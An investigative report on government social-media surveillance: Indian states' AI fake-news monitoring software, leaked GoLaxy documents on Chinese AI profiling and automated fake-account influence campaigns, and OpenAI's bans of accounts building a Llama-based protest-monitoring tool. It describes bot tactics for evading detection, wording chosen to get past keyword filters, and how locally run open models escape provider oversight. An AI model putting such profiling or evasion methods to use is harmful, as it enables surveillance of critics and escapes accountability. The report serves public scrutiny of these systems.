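Policing in India is mainly the job of the states, and several state governments have recently approved or ordered software to find fake news. The Congress party governs two of these states, Karnataka and Telangana, while its rival, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), leads the government of Maharashtra as well as the national government. Courts sometimes rule against these state governments, and journalists read their tenders. Political surveillance should therefore be easier to stop than in Vietnam, if someone acts before the police start using the software.

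### Karnataka's Social Media Analytics Solution

On 5 February 2026, the cabinet of the southern state of Karnataka approved a "Social Media Analytics Solution" for 67.26 crore rupees (672.6 million rupees, about $7 million). Asianet Newsable reports that 50 crore will pay for three years of software and 14 crore for staff, running costs and taxes, which leaves about 3 crore unexplained. The Home Department, which controls the police, will run the project in all 31 districts, according to Deccan Herald's *Karnataka Cabinet clears Rs 67 crore AI-driven software to track fake news* (2026).

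A central command centre will scan Facebook, YouTube, X, Instagram and other sites. The News Minute lists hate speech, deepfakes, networks of automated accounts and "multilingual narratives" among the things the software should detect. If the software finds content about crimes such as child trafficking, support for terrorism or incitement to murder, the centre will immediately alert the local district authorities and give them a location. Districts will also receive maps of emerging threats.

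The software does more than issue warnings. HK Patil, the state's law minister, said in South First's *Karnataka Cabinet approves AI-driven Social Media Analytical Solution to check fake news* (2026) that it helps in "identifying the original source of misinformation". It will also collect evidence from the platforms so that police can register a first information report (FIR), the document that opens a criminal investigation in India. In the fuel-price example, this amounts to trying to find which account started a claim and then preparing a case file on its owner.

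The software can at best trace a rumour to the earliest post in its own collection, which may not be the source. If the rumour began in a private WhatsApp group, the first person to repeat it in public would look like its author.

Patil exempted mainstream media and outlets registered with the state's Information Department, but warned that "fake media banners and houses will not be spared". The exemption protects established newspapers and broadcasters but not small news sites, people who report on their own YouTube channels or ordinary residents, who are less able to pay for a lawyer. It also depends on recognition, which the state can give or refuse.

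Officials have described the human role in conflicting ways. Patil said that the system would work "without human interference" and that "no party or government will benefit". But according to The Week's *What is Karnataka government's Rs 67 crore AI-powered system* (2026), the government insists that the tool will only flag content and that human authorities will decide how to respond. Patil may have meant that politicians would not choose the targets. Even so, the government has not publicly explained who will review a flag before it reaches a district officer, or who may search for a particular account. Girish Linganna, a defence analyst, told The Week he feared that the system would, for example, remove a farmer's online complaint about unfair crop prices as fake. Officials have described alerts rather than removals, but an alert could still draw police attention to the farmer.

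Bhatkallys' *Karnataka cabinet clears Rs 67-crore AI system to monitor social media* (2026) reports that, after the cabinet's approval, a tender committee was to settle the technical specifications and then invite bids online. No public report names a supplier or a launch date. The government has meanwhile put Priyank Kharge, long the state's information technology minister, in charge of the Home Department as well, so one minister now oversees both the people who check claims and the people who investigate crimes. In June 2026 he said that police had orders to act strictly against people who upload videos containing fake news or hate speech, according to Madhyamam's *സോഷ്യല്‍ മീഡിയ നിരീക്ഷണം ശക്തമാക്കും* (2026). A month later he announced that the two departments would jointly run an Information Disorder Tackling Unit with special contact points at the platforms, according to News Arena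 India's *Karnataka plans fake news crackdown unit* (2026).

### What an earlier trial produced

Karnataka has already tried a unit of the same name. Kharge first promised a "heavy fact-checking unit" in June 2023, a few weeks after Congress won the state election. ThePrint notes that he was speaking to reporters just after filing a police complaint against senior BJP leaders. The chief minister at the time, Siddaramaiah, said "previous political opponents" had used false news to create unrest, according to Newslaundry's *Previous political opponents tried to create unrest* (2023). The accusation may have been fair, but it means the unit's founders had named their opponents as a source of fake news before the unit checked any posts.

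The unit ran for 90 days during the 2024 national election. Deccan Herald's *Karnataka govt forms panel to frame fact-check mechanism* reports that the unit scanned 64,000 articles a day, or about 5.8 million over the trial. It completed 537 fact-checks and classed 500 of the items as "threats". At least 18 police reports (FIRs) followed.

In Thailand, 40% of the results that the Anti-Fake News Center published were accurate claims, while in Karnataka, 93% of the checked items were "threats". Karnataka's staff may have checked only the most obvious falsehoods, or "threat" may have meant something broader than a false claim.

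Those 18 FIRs are the closest thing to evidence from India that police used such a system's output against people. The published total includes no names or posts, so the cases could concern insults to a candidate or rumours that might have started a riot. An FIR only opens an investigation, and the number of convictions is unknown.

### Fact-checking, opinion and policing in one purchase

The national government had tried to buy similar software in 2018, when Broadcast Engineering Consultants India Limited (BECIL), a state-owned company under the information ministry, sought to create a Social Media Communication Hub. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, says the project collapsed after public outrage and a Supreme Court case.

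BECIL issued another, less ambitious tender on 13 May 2020 for "fact verification and disinformation detection", and gave bidders one week to respond. The foundation lists eight items in the scope of work. Only two, the rapid verification of claims and the writing of corrections, deal directly with whether something is true. Three are about who is posting, and required the supplier to identify influential spreaders and their location, analyse the links between them, and monitor individuals who upload disinformation. The rest covered coordinated campaigns, sentiment analysis and an archive for long-term storage. Newslaundry's *I&B ministry PSU floats tender to identify fake news and disinformation* reports experts' warning that the search for "key influencers" was akin to a "witch hunt".

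Telangana, Karnataka's neighbour, sought a wider range of tools in a single tender. On 18 August 2025 a state-owned company invited bids for four products on behalf of the Telangana Cyber Security Bureau, which investigates cybercrime. One was Talkwalker, social listening software that businesses use to follow their brands. South First's *Cyber-policing or cyber-snooping?* (2025) reports that Talkwalker would cover news sites, blogs, forums and the main social networks. The bureau wanted it to track misinformation and also to "monitor public sentiment and manage public relations", according to the tender as quoted in Siasat's *Telangana govt seeks bids for Israeli software to hack into phones*.

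Another of the four was Cellebrite Inseyets, a phone forensics tool. *Owaisi questions Telangana Police's bid for cyber tools, experts cite long-standing use* (Sunku, 2025) details the specifications, which include unlocking phones by trying passwords until one works. The software also had to use login details from seized devices to copy data from more than 60 social media and cloud applications, while imitating the owner's phone to avoid triggering a security alert.

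Police must have a phone in their hands to use Cellebrite's tool, so an opposition politician went too far in comparing the purchase to Pegasus, spyware that can infect a phone remotely. Digital rights researcher Srinivas Kodali also noted that the Telangana police had used Cellebrite products for more than a decade. The listening tool raises a different problem, because managing the government's public relations falls outside the tender's stated purpose of improving "evidence handling and complaint processing". A cybercrime unit with both tools could go from tracking opinion about the government to unlocking phones, and nothing in the published specifications separates the two tasks.

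This became more worrying a month later. On 23 September 2025, a senior officer told cybercrime inspectors to open "history sheets" on people repeatedly accused in social media cases, South First reports. Police use these files to monitor habitual offenders. The instruction requires only accusations, so police could open a file on someone who has never been convicted.

In March 2026 the police in Hyderabad, Telangana's capital, ordered a social media monitoring platform called Blura Saga for their Social Media Unit, according to its supplier, Blue Cloud Softech Solutions. The supplier's press release, published in Lokmat Times as *Blue Cloud Softech Solutions Ltd (BCSSL) Receives Purchase Orders* (2026), advertises real-time alerts on "emerging narratives", sentiment analysis, misinformation detection and help with official clarifications. As a listed company, Blue Cloud has good reason to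 report its orders accurately, but its description of the product is still advertising. It gave neither a price nor a start date, and the police did not answer questions from Tech Observer for its article *Hyderabad Police deploys AI platform to monitor social media*. The British company Logically has also held contracts in India.

In March 2025 Maharashtra released 100 million rupees ($1.2 million) for a centre that would use AI to follow news about the government in print, in broadcasts and online, and sort it into "positive" and "negative", whether or not it was true. A private consultancy would write the reports. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2025) warned that this could lead reporters to censor themselves. The chief minister, Devendra Fadnavis, had already said that the centre did not seek to control the media but would give "the truth about it or the facts" to reporters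 who produce negative news.

Sorting coverage into positive and negative shows officials who is critical of them but not who is wrong, because an accurate report about a collapsed bridge is negative and a flattering false one is positive. Maharashtra may have planned little more than a larger version of what press offices everywhere do when they collect cuttings and call journalists to complain.

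| System | Checking claims | Gauging opinion | Finding or investigating people | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National tender, 2020 | Verification and corrections | Sentiment analysis | Influential spreaders, their location and links | Tender; no award known |
| Maharashtra, 2025 | "Facts" offered to reporters | Positive or negative coverage | None announced | Funds approved |
| Telangana, 2025 | Tracking misinformation | Public sentiment and public relations | Unlocking phones and copying app data | Tender; no award known |
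| Karnataka, 2026 | Fact-checking | None announced | Source tracing and evidence for FIRs | Approved; no contract known |
| Hyderabad, 2026 | Detection and clarifications | Public sentiment | Alerts to a police unit | Bought, according to the supplier |

### The officials' case

Officials in Karnataka argue that false posts can start violence faster than people can read them. Patil said the volume and speed of posts had overwhelmed the state's existing fact-checking team, a Home Department cell and a unit in the police's criminal investigation department. Siddaramaiah had warned in 2023 of mob attacks and riots. *AI in policing*, an editorial in the Bengaluru newspaper Deccan Herald, largely accepts this argument. It notes that social media posts have repeatedly set off unrest in the state and that early warnings could save lives. It also notes that software misreads sarcasm and local dialects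 and can expose harmless people to legal harassment.

They are right about the volume, but more software would not remove the shortage of people who can check claims. The 2024 trial produced about six fact-checks a day. If 1% of its 64,000 daily articles were false and a tool had the 95% sensitivity and specificity assumed earlier, it would flag 608 false articles and 3,168 that were not false every day. Many would repeat the same claim, so grouping articles by claim would reduce the work considerably. Somebody would still have to check each distinct claim, and a unit that falls behind will be tempted to pass on unchecked flags.

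The danger of communal violence is a better reason for alerts than for tracing who wrote a post. If a rumour about child kidnappers is spreading in a town, district officials need to know the claim, the place and the time. They can then send officers and publish a correction without knowing who wrote the post. A name matters when someone is deliberately organising an attack, but the police could request it from the platform in that case rather than trace sources routinely. The tool would also miss some of the most dangerous rumours. ThePrint reported in 2023 that the state planned to stay in touch with WhatsApp, X and Meta, but software that scans public posts cannot read WhatsApp's encrypted messages.

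The national government has shown that a response can address a claim without targeting the person who posted it. In July 2026 it told all ministries to post factual rebuttals within two hours of a misleading post (Singh, 2026, *Secretaries told to check fake news in two hours*). That leaves little time to establish the facts, and the order followed an online backlash over a leaked exam paper rather than a riot.

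The published results of Karnataka's trial count articles, checks and FIRs, which measure the unit's activity. They do not list any violence that the trial prevented.

### What Indian law requires

In 2017 nine judges of the Supreme Court unanimously held, in *K.S. Puttaswamy v. Union of India*, that privacy is a fundamental right. A government may intrude on it only if a law permits the intrusion, the aim is legitimate and the intrusion is proportionate to that aim. Preventing riots is a legitimate aim, but Karnataka's system is more open to challenge on whether a law permits it and whether it is proportionate.

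When reporters asked whether the law allowed the state to scan posts, Patil replied that there was "absolutely no bar". He also told reporters, "Law will come later". Under the Puttaswamy test, however, the state needs a law that authorises an intrusion, not just the absence of a law against it. The Internet Freedom Foundation argued in a legal notice to BECIL in June 2020 that the tender had no basis in any statute. Asaduddin Owaisi, a member of parliament from Hyderabad, made a similar argument about Telangana's tender and added that surveillance needs oversight by a judge.

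The states' best reply is that public posts are not private, so an officer who reads them does not invade anyone's privacy. The foundation cites one of the Puttaswamy judges, who wrote that people may keep an expectation of privacy on social media. But that passage is about posts meant for a limited audience, and listening tools mostly collect posts that anyone can see. The foundation argues more persuasively that people who post an opinion cannot reasonably foresee that an agency will store it indefinitely and combine it with their other posts into a profile. The profile may also be wrong, because someone who shares a post or uses a hashtag does not necessarily agree with it. The foundation adds that mapping the links between users threatens freedom of association as well as privacy. Indian courts would still have to decide how far the privacy test covers the mass analysis of public posts.

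A second constraint comes from the Bombay High Court, which in September 2024 struck down a 2023 amendment to the national government's internet rules. The amendment allowed a central fact-check unit to identify false content about the government online. The court held that the rules were vague and broad, violated the rights to equality and free speech, and could have a "chilling effect" on users and platforms. Kharge said the ruling would not affect Karnataka's plans, because the state would check facts under existing law without seeking an amendment.

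Kharge has a point. The court ruled on a power to label content as false, with consequences for the platforms that carried it, and software that only alerts police does not use that power. The ruling bears much more directly on the state's proposed Misinformation and Fake News (Prohibition) Bill. According to South First, the bill would let a six-member authority block or ban content it considered false. The members would be a minister, who would chair it, two state legislators, two company representatives chosen by the state and a senior civil servant. None of them would have to be a judge, journalist or fact-checker. In Deccan Herald's *Experts slam Karnataka's 'fake news' bill* (2025), the Internet Freedom Foundation warns that the bill would again give politicians "the power to decide what counts as 'truth'".

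India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, but it offers little protection against this monitoring. When the foundation objected to the 2020 tender, India had no general data protection law, and people had no way to correct or delete what an agency held about them. The Act is meant to fill that gap, but Tech Observer points out that it gives government agencies broad exemptions for national security and public order. A police force that monitors social media to prevent riots can easily cite public order. The Act also does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which is most of what a listening tool collects.

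### Whether courts and the press act in time

India's courts protect critics, though often after they have been harmed. In February and March 2025, Telangana police registered three FIRs against Nalla Balu, an opposition activist, for posts on X. One described the chief minister's record as "No Vision, No Mission. Only 20% Commission!" Alt News' *Social media arrests* reports that police arrested him in June. The state's high court threw out all three cases in September and issued guidelines for future ones. On 2 February 2026, three days before Karnataka approved its software, the Supreme Court refused to interfere with the high court's decision. No public evidence links the case to a listening tool, and the FIRs came before the Telangana tender.

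The guidelines could limit what the police do with a flagged post. ThePrint describes eight points that forbid "mechanical" arrests over online speech and set a high threshold of violence for using criminal law. Under another guideline in LiveLaw's *State of Telangana versus Nalla Balu @ Durgam Shashidhar Goud & Anr* (2026), police must verify that the complainant has standing. These rules bind the police in Telangana, but Karnataka has its own high court. The rules apply when somebody wants to open a case, and an officer can search for critics, read their posts and keep a list without opening one.

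Opponents can intervene earlier, as they did when they stopped the 2018 hub before it began work. This is easier when a government has published a rule that a court can strike down, as it had with the central fact-check unit. Legislation also attracts scrutiny. Karnataka's hate speech bill has stalled because the governor reserved it for the president's approval, citing vague definitions that could suppress legitimate dissent. The cabinet then approved software to detect hate speech under existing law, without waiting for the bill, and so avoided the stage at which others could have objected.

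The Karnataka press covered the cabinet's decision within a day, before the state had invited bids. South First reported on Telangana's tender more than five weeks after its date. In Hyderabad, the supplier announced the orders only after the police had placed them, so there was no chance to debate the specifications first.

In Karnataka, the tender specifications are the best opportunity to add safeguards. They could require the software to group posts by claim, allow searches for an account only with a judge's approval, and record every such search for a reviewer outside the Home Department. Once the state signs a three-year contract, changing the software would take a new agreement with the supplier or a court order.

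## GoLaxy: a Chinese research spin-off that profiles political figures

The Institute of Computing Technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state-owned research body, developed its own monitoring software and set up a company, GoLaxy (Zhongke Tianji in Chinese), to sell it. GoLaxy's leaked internal documents describe a system that tracks a political topic, identifies the people discussing it and replies to them through fake accounts. The 399 pages contain some finished work, but also sales pitches, plans and funding requests, and press reports have not always distinguished between them.

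### A market for early warnings

GoLaxy was selling a Public Opinion Monitoring System to governments and companies as early as 2009, according to *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, a US policy institute. Advertising for the system cited the 2008 Sanlu scandal, in which contaminated milk powder made infants ill across China. Health officials could have used such a system to notice parents' complaints early and withdraw the product, but a dairy company or local government could also have used it to find and suppress those complaints.

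Demand for monitoring services grew after 2016, when a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding promptly to "public opinion incidents", or online controversies. An incident that escalates can damage an official's career. Police and propaganda departments now routinely buy these services, as do universities, courts, hospitals and tax offices. Ohlberg finds that no supplier dominates the market. Many companies compete for the contracts, including affiliates of state media such as People's Daily and Xinhua, and agencies often choose a local firm.

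An office in this position needs to hear about a complaint before it spreads, whether or not the complaint is true. Suppliers also sell products for responding to complaints. One, Army Dog, lets an administrator assign tasks and talking points to paid or volunteer commenters, time their posts and check that they have done the work.

On Chinese platforms, officials can also have a post deleted. They generally can't on X or Facebook, so they have to rely on comments there. Ohlberg reports that even authorities in small cities with few international ties now want suppliers to cover Western platforms and control thousands of fake accounts, because a controversy can start among Chinese people overseas.

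### What the file contains

In April 2025 a security researcher sent the documents to Brett Goldstein, a former US government technologist at Vanderbilt University. A GoLaxy employee unhappy about pay and working conditions appears to have leaked them, according to The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025). Goldstein's colleague Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, told The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* that he was "very skeptical" at first. Current and former US officials later supported the main findings in interviews with The New York Times. Goldstein and Benson have put the file online in *The GoLaxy Documents* so that others can check it.

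Most of the documents are undated, and most of the rest are from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The documents show how far the company's ambitions exceeded its business. In a table of sales targets for 2020, GoLaxy set its security department a goal of 42 million yuan (about $6 million) and assigned more than half of it to three salespeople it had not yet hired.

GoLaxy's data collection was further along. Citing the documents, The New York Times reports that the company collected tens of millions of items from the Chinese platform Weibo, 1.8 million WeChat articles a day, four million posts from X and 10,000 from Facebook. An undated internal note lists running totals of 246 million posts and other items from 32 million Twitter accounts, and 434 million from 45 million Weibo accounts. The low Facebook figure suggests that the company had trouble getting data from that platform.

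### From a keyword to a person to a reply

GoLaxy calls its main product GoPro, short for an "intelligent propaganda system". A script for a presentation to visiting Academy leaders, apparently from 2020, divides the system into four parts:

- **Following events.** The software collects posts and news about a region and groups them into each day's political events. It measures how far each event has spread and labels the stance of the main media outlets and accounts.
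- **Finding targets.** It looks for the organisations and key people behind an event, then profiles their habits, political leanings and opinions.
- **Writing content.** It continues a text that a user has started, rewords a draft into several versions and composes longer pieces.
- **Distributing it.** Hundreds of automated accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram, which imitate real people, post, comment and repost in batches.

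Anyone who monitors narratives would recognise the first part. A separate design document explains how a user gets from there to a person. The user enters keywords, accounts of interest, dates, a platform and a region, and the laboratory's data service returns a group of matching accounts. Selecting an account opens a page showing how active its owner is and which words and topics they use. The database has fields for real name, sex, email address, birthday and location, but none for whether anything the person wrote was false. The search is the second query from the fuel-price example, with a personal file attached to each result.

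In the file's planning slides, GoLaxy lists several concerns under "political security", including political rumours, petitioners abroad who disrupt leaders' visits, and the spread of "colour revolutions" into China. Petitioners are people who take grievances to higher authorities, often about local officials. GoLaxy treats their protests and false rumours as the same kind of problem.

The slides also propose a response. Staff would build up accounts on Facebook, YouTube, Twitter and Telegram, then post "rational" comments beneath anti-China accounts to divide the groups around them. The team wanted to start with Hong Kong's legislative elections, in Cantonese and English. These were proposals for future work, and the slides list too little special data and too few practical applications as problems.

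In a funding proposal, the team says that older products monitored opinion to help keep order at home, while GoPro would be a "closed loop" that assesses a situation, chooses a target, finds a weak point, delivers a message and measures the effect. The team replaced words such as "war" and "attack" with Latin initials, perhaps to get past keyword filters.

### The 3,000 key actors in Hong Kong

The most widely repeated example concerns Hong Kong's national security law of 2020, which expanded Chinese control over the city. In the script for the Academy's leaders, the presenter says the team monitored 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users and identified more than 3,000 main participants (about one account in 60) and over 100 opinion leaders.

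In a shorter version of the same pitch, GoLaxy instead says it found the 3,000 people among 9.66 million Twitter users as well as the 180,000 in Hong Kong, and that they relate to both the law and a planned visit to Taiwan by the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo. Searching a pool more than 50 times as large, for an extra event, would be unlikely to produce the same total. The number looks more like a round figure for a presentation than a measurement, and neither version gives an error rate.

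Some of the 180,000 users may never have lived in Hong Kong. According to the internal note on data collection, the team hoped to profile 200,000 of the city's roughly 750,000 Twitter users. The team had inferred users' locations and found just over 170,000 accounts that were "possibly" in Hong Kong.

The New York Times reports that GoLaxy also spread messages playing down opposition to the law. GoLaxy denies doing any work related to Hong Kong, but in the shorter pitch the team lists the central government's Hong Kong and Macao Affairs Office among the users of its technology. If that is true, an unreliable list of 3,000 people could have reached officials with power over them.

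### Taiwan's politicians and voters

Doublethink Lab, a Taipei research group that studies Chinese influence operations, has published the fullest analysis of the Taiwan material. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises it. The database contains detailed files on 170 politicians, including President William Lai, which list their education, religion, birthplace and home area. It also covers 75 parties, more than 13,000 religious organisations and nearly 24,000 civic associations.

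The database also includes about 23 million household registration records from closed databases, roughly one for every person in Taiwan. Social listening could not have collected these records, because people don't post them online. They could help an analyst identify the person behind an account.

GoLaxy connects this information in a "knowledge graph", a database of people and organisations and the links between them. Each party's entry includes its founders, leaders, contact details and "attitude toward China". According to Taipei Times (2026), a user can search for politicians who organise anti-China campaigns in a particular place and belong to the "pan-green" camp, which opposes unification with China. The graph also links party leaders to their offices and geographical coordinates, so a user can search by political opinion and find a person's name and location.

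Another project would gather at least 50,000 news articles and sort the people in them into "hardliner", "friendly", "swing" and "objective" groups, with at least 1,000 key figures in each. A campaign could use such a list to choose whom to attack and whom to court. GoLaxy also wanted at least 100 virtual characters that could talk to Taiwanese people in Mandarin, Hoklo and English. Taipei Times writes that GoLaxy created these characters, while The Online Citizen describes them as a plan. They were more likely a plan, because the repeated "at least" suggests targets in a proposal.

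The best evidence that GoLaxy did real monitoring is a weekly report on Taiwan's presidential race, dated 1 December 2023 and issued under the company's name. It covers 634,448 items from one week. About 85% were reactions such as likes, comments and reposts, and the other 94,791 were original posts and articles, more than two thirds of them from news media. GoLaxy charts coverage of the three main parties and estimates that only 6% of the discussion was favourable to one candidate's proposal to let mainland Chinese students take jobs in Taiwan.

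A newspaper or a campaign office could have written most of the report, but the final page gives advice to the Chinese side. GoLaxy recommends mobilising an "online army" against the ruling party's claims that its main rival, the Kuomintang, was selling out Taiwan. It is not known whether anyone acted on this. GoLaxy expected the third candidate, Ko Wen-je, to be pushed to the margins, but he won about 26% of the vote. The ruling party's candidate, Lai, won the presidency.

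### How many Americans?

Accounts of GoLaxy's US profiles conflict. The New York Times reports that GoLaxy claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress, and that all those named in the documents were Republicans. It also reports profiles of more than 2,000 other public figures and 4,000 right-wing influencers and supporters of President Trump. Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025) describes the lawmakers as "at least 117 sitting" members. According to The Online Citizen, a dashboard for US elections covered all members of the 117th Congress, which sat from 2021 to 2023, along with more than 4,000 political figures and 5,000 journalists.

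The difference matters because a full Congress has 535 voting members. Since 117 is repeated, somebody seems to have confused the number of the Congress with the number of people in it. In either case, the documents do not show how much GoLaxy knew about each politician or what it did with the information. A list of lawmakers and their positions on China could be little more than the kind of directory a lobbying firm keeps.

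In a specification from March 2024, GoLaxy's designers planned a personal profile that users could assemble by dragging panels onto a page. The panels include a family tree, a map of social ties, a daily count of the person's statements, their leanings and a chart of the hours when they are online. The US election template is mostly ordinary political news, such as polls, donations and candidates' schedules, but clicking on a candidate's picture would open one of these profiles.

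Parts of the system existed only in outline. The designers wrote that the requirements were still undecided for the tools that would analyse links between people and place them on a map. They had decided that each user would see only shared topics and their own, because the choice of topic is sensitive. This access control hides an analyst's interests from colleagues but does not protect the person being profiled.

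### Customers, denials and four accounts

GoLaxy's own documents list prominent customers, but the lists are inconsistent. The shorter pitch claims users in the Ministry of State Security, China's main spy agency, and in military intelligence. A later project overview, according to The Online Citizen, names the national internet regulator, the Taiwan Affairs Office, a military science commission and Unit 61716, which runs psychological operations against Taiwan. Former US officials told The New York Times that American spy agencies had information confirming GoLaxy's work with Chinese intelligence. Business records are stronger evidence, though the sales they show are less dramatic. The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025) found three customers: the Communist Party's internet offices in Tibet and Qinghai, and an anonymous "A Unit", a label that military and intelligence buyers often use.

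GoLaxy told The New York Times that it was a "purely independent commercial enterprise" with no ties to any government agency. It denied building bot networks or psychological profiles and said it had done no work on elections. It said its products relied mainly on open-source data "without specially collecting data targeting U.S. officials". Some of this is hard to reconcile with the evidence, since the weekly report on Taiwan's election has the company's name on it and a state institute owns a fifth of the firm. The statement about US officials is worded more carefully, because a system that collects data on everyone may not "specially" target anybody. After the newspaper asked for comment, Goldstein saw pages about government relationships disappear from GoLaxy's website.

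There is much less evidence of GoLaxy using fake accounts than its pitches imply. Doublethink Lab identified four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran. GoLaxy engineers whose names and photographs appear in the documents had followed or befriended two of the accounts. Ohlberg reports that the known accounts were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be used in sophisticated campaigns. The New York Times describes one earlier effort that seems to have made little difference, in which the company used fake Facebook accounts to spread Elon Musk's praise for China's Covid policies.

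Goldstein and Benson wrote in their essay, reprinted by The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), that GoLaxy was "already undertaking" AI-driven influence operations. Ohlberg is more cautious, finding that fully automated systems were still largely being tested and that most products relied on human operators. The internal documents support her finding. In November 2020, for example, GoLaxy's engineers made bots pause for five minutes after each post and spaced likes and follows hours apart because they had too few internet addresses to disguise the activity.

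Newer language models could reduce the work. GoLaxy says on its website that its public platform uses models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to The New York Times. Goldstein makes the broader claim, reported by SC Media, that GoLaxy uses DeepSeek to help create fake profiles and spread messages. Most of the dated documents are older than DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, so they can't confirm or rule out this use. R1 is an open-weight model, so DeepSeek could not police GoLaxy's use of it.

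| Claim | Level of evidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GoLaxy monitored Taiwan's election | Operated | Weekly report under the company's name |
| It compiled files on Taiwanese politicians and groups | Operated | Doublethink Lab's analysis of the database |
| It found 3,000 key actors in Hong Kong | Advertised | Two pitches that disagree |
| It profiled US politicians | Advertised | The company's claims; level of detail unknown |
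| Party offices in Tibet and Qinghai were customers | Bought | Business records; product unknown |
| It ran fake accounts | Operated | Four accounts and one reported Covid campaign |
| GoPro can run influence campaigns automatically | Advertised | Pitches and proposals; mostly in testing |

No public evidence connects a GoLaxy profile to an arrest or to the harassment of a named person. Such evidence is unlikely to surface without another leak, because the company's likely customers include security agencies.

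### What the institute could have controlled

The institute controlled nearly everything at the start. According to the script for the Academy's leaders, it made intelligent propaganda one of its eight research priorities and put more than 50 people on the work before the state had funded it. The laboratory supplied both the data and the servers for the module that turns a keyword into a list of people, so GoPro began as something close to a hosted tool. The laboratory could have left out real names and birthdays, recorded every search for an individual or refused to build individual profiles.

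But the researchers' presenter asked the Academy's leaders to help them work more closely with the propaganda department, the military and the Ministry of State Security. As in Bac Kan, a purpose limitation rule would not have prohibited any of this work.

Once GoLaxy was selling to the state, the institute could control it only as a part-owner. The Wire China found that the institute held its 20% stake through an asset management company, one of whose executives sat on GoLaxy's board. The chairman was a longtime Academy researcher. Ohlberg names a different man in that post, the institute's deputy director, but on either account the institute was represented on the board. Its representatives could have objected to a contract, though they would have had much less chance of checking what a spy agency did with the software on its own computers, or of getting the software back.

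Publication would have been even harder to reverse, because anyone can use a published method and there is no contract to cancel. For 2021, the team planned ten academic papers, ten patents or software registrations and an open-source platform for its algorithms. The papers were to cover text generation, opinion mining and user profiling, which researchers also study for harmless reasons.

The institute's refusal might not have denied the state much. Many vendors sold monitoring, so a hospital or a county government could have bought it from another one. Military and intelligence customers might have found a laboratory of this quality harder to replace, so refusing them would have mattered more.

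Outsiders have some influence over the supply of money, hardware and expertise. Ohlberg urges Western universities to consider the Academy's work on social media manipulation before they agree to joint research. The United States has put the institute and GoLaxy's largest shareholder, the computer maker Sugon, on a trade blacklist. Such measures can slow a company down without protecting the people already in its database.

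*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) describes a regular path from the Academy's laboratories to companies that sell to the state, including Geedge Networks, a network monitoring company separate from GoLaxy. Schneier on Security's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* (2025) quotes an observation that a number of American surveillance and propaganda firms also began as academic projects and grew by chasing government contracts. A university in a country with independent courts could license its software on condition that nobody uses it to profile individuals, and sue a company that breaks the terms. GoLaxy's institute would have had to sue its own government's security services, in courts that answer to the same ruling party.

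## OpenAI's account bans: what a model provider can see and stop

The US company OpenAI hosts ChatGPT, so it can examine users' requests and close their accounts. GoLaxy's parent institute had no such control over software it had already sold. Since early 2025, OpenAI has banned several groups of users who were designing or advertising systems to monitor critics of the Chinese government. There is no public evidence that these bans stopped any monitoring system.

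### Operation Peer Review

In February 2025 OpenAI announced that it had banned a group of accounts that probably originated in China. Its report *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes users who wrote in Chinese, kept mainland office hours and seemed to type their prompts by hand. They looked up think tanks and politicians, and had ChatGPT translate screenshots, some announcing protests for Uyghur rights in Western cities. They also used ChatGPT to debug code and write promotional material for what appeared to be a social listening tool.

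The users called this tool the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to their sales pitch, it collected posts and comments from X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, picked out those about Chinese politics and society, especially calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China, and reported the results to the Chinese authorities. The users also had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had been sent to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in countries including Germany, Britain and the United States.

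The pitch offers the second query from the fuel-price example, the search for whoever called the protest, as a finished product. OpenAI's summary of the pitch includes nothing about whether a post is true.

OpenAI saw people write the sales pitch but could not verify its claims, and people who write sales pitches have an obvious reason to exaggerate. The evidence therefore puts Qianyue at the lowest level, advertised, although somebody had evidently written code for it. Metz (2025), in *OpenAI Uncovers Evidence of A.I.-Powered Chinese Surveillance Tool*, reported that OpenAI had evidence that a Chinese security operation had built the tool, which goes further than OpenAI's own case study. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, was more careful, telling journalists that his description came from "the materials they were generating themselves", according to The Star's *OpenAI bans accounts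 appearing to work on a surveillance tool* (2025).

### The model named in the code

The user of a separate account in the same group asked ChatGPT to debug code that seemed designed to run the listening tool. The code most often specified "llama3.1:8b", run through Ollama, to analyse posts and generate text. Llama 3.1 8B is an open-weight model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. Ollama is a free program that runs such models on the user's own computer. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* notes that the smaller Llama models typically run on the chips in PCs and mobile devices.

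If the operators finished the program, it would collect a post, pass the text to Llama on their own machine, receive a label such as "calls for a protest" and save the result in a database. Because the operators would be running a downloaded copy of the model, neither OpenAI nor Meta would see the post or the label, and neither could stop the program by closing an account or cutting off access.

OpenAI writes that it cannot see "whether, how, or where" anyone used the code. It adds that judging the impact would require information from others, including the operators of any open-source models involved. But when a model is run locally, its operator is the person under suspicion.

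The ban took away the programmer's assistant, but not any code that ChatGPT had already corrected. Other assistants were available, and the same account also mentioned Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and a DeepSeek model. The operators may not have needed a large model either. In one of the tests described earlier, a small model trained to identify stance beat the best large model without that training.

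Meta responded, in a statement quoted in The Star, that if its model was involved, it was probably one of many available to the users, including Chinese ones. It added that Chinese companies were releasing open models as fast as American companies. Meta is probably right that withholding Llama would not have stopped Qianyue, so any one company's refusal is likely to achieve little. Meta still had no means of enforcing its own rules against the tool.

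OpenAI found out about this Llama-based tool only because a programmer asked ChatGPT to fix it. OpenAI would have no record of a team that also used an open-weight model for debugging.

### Later reports: a "probe", a police account and "key persons"

OpenAI has since found more people seeking help with similar projects. In June 2025, its *Operation "VAGue Focus"* described a network that advertised automated scraping to identify influential voices on social media, though OpenAI could not verify the claim.

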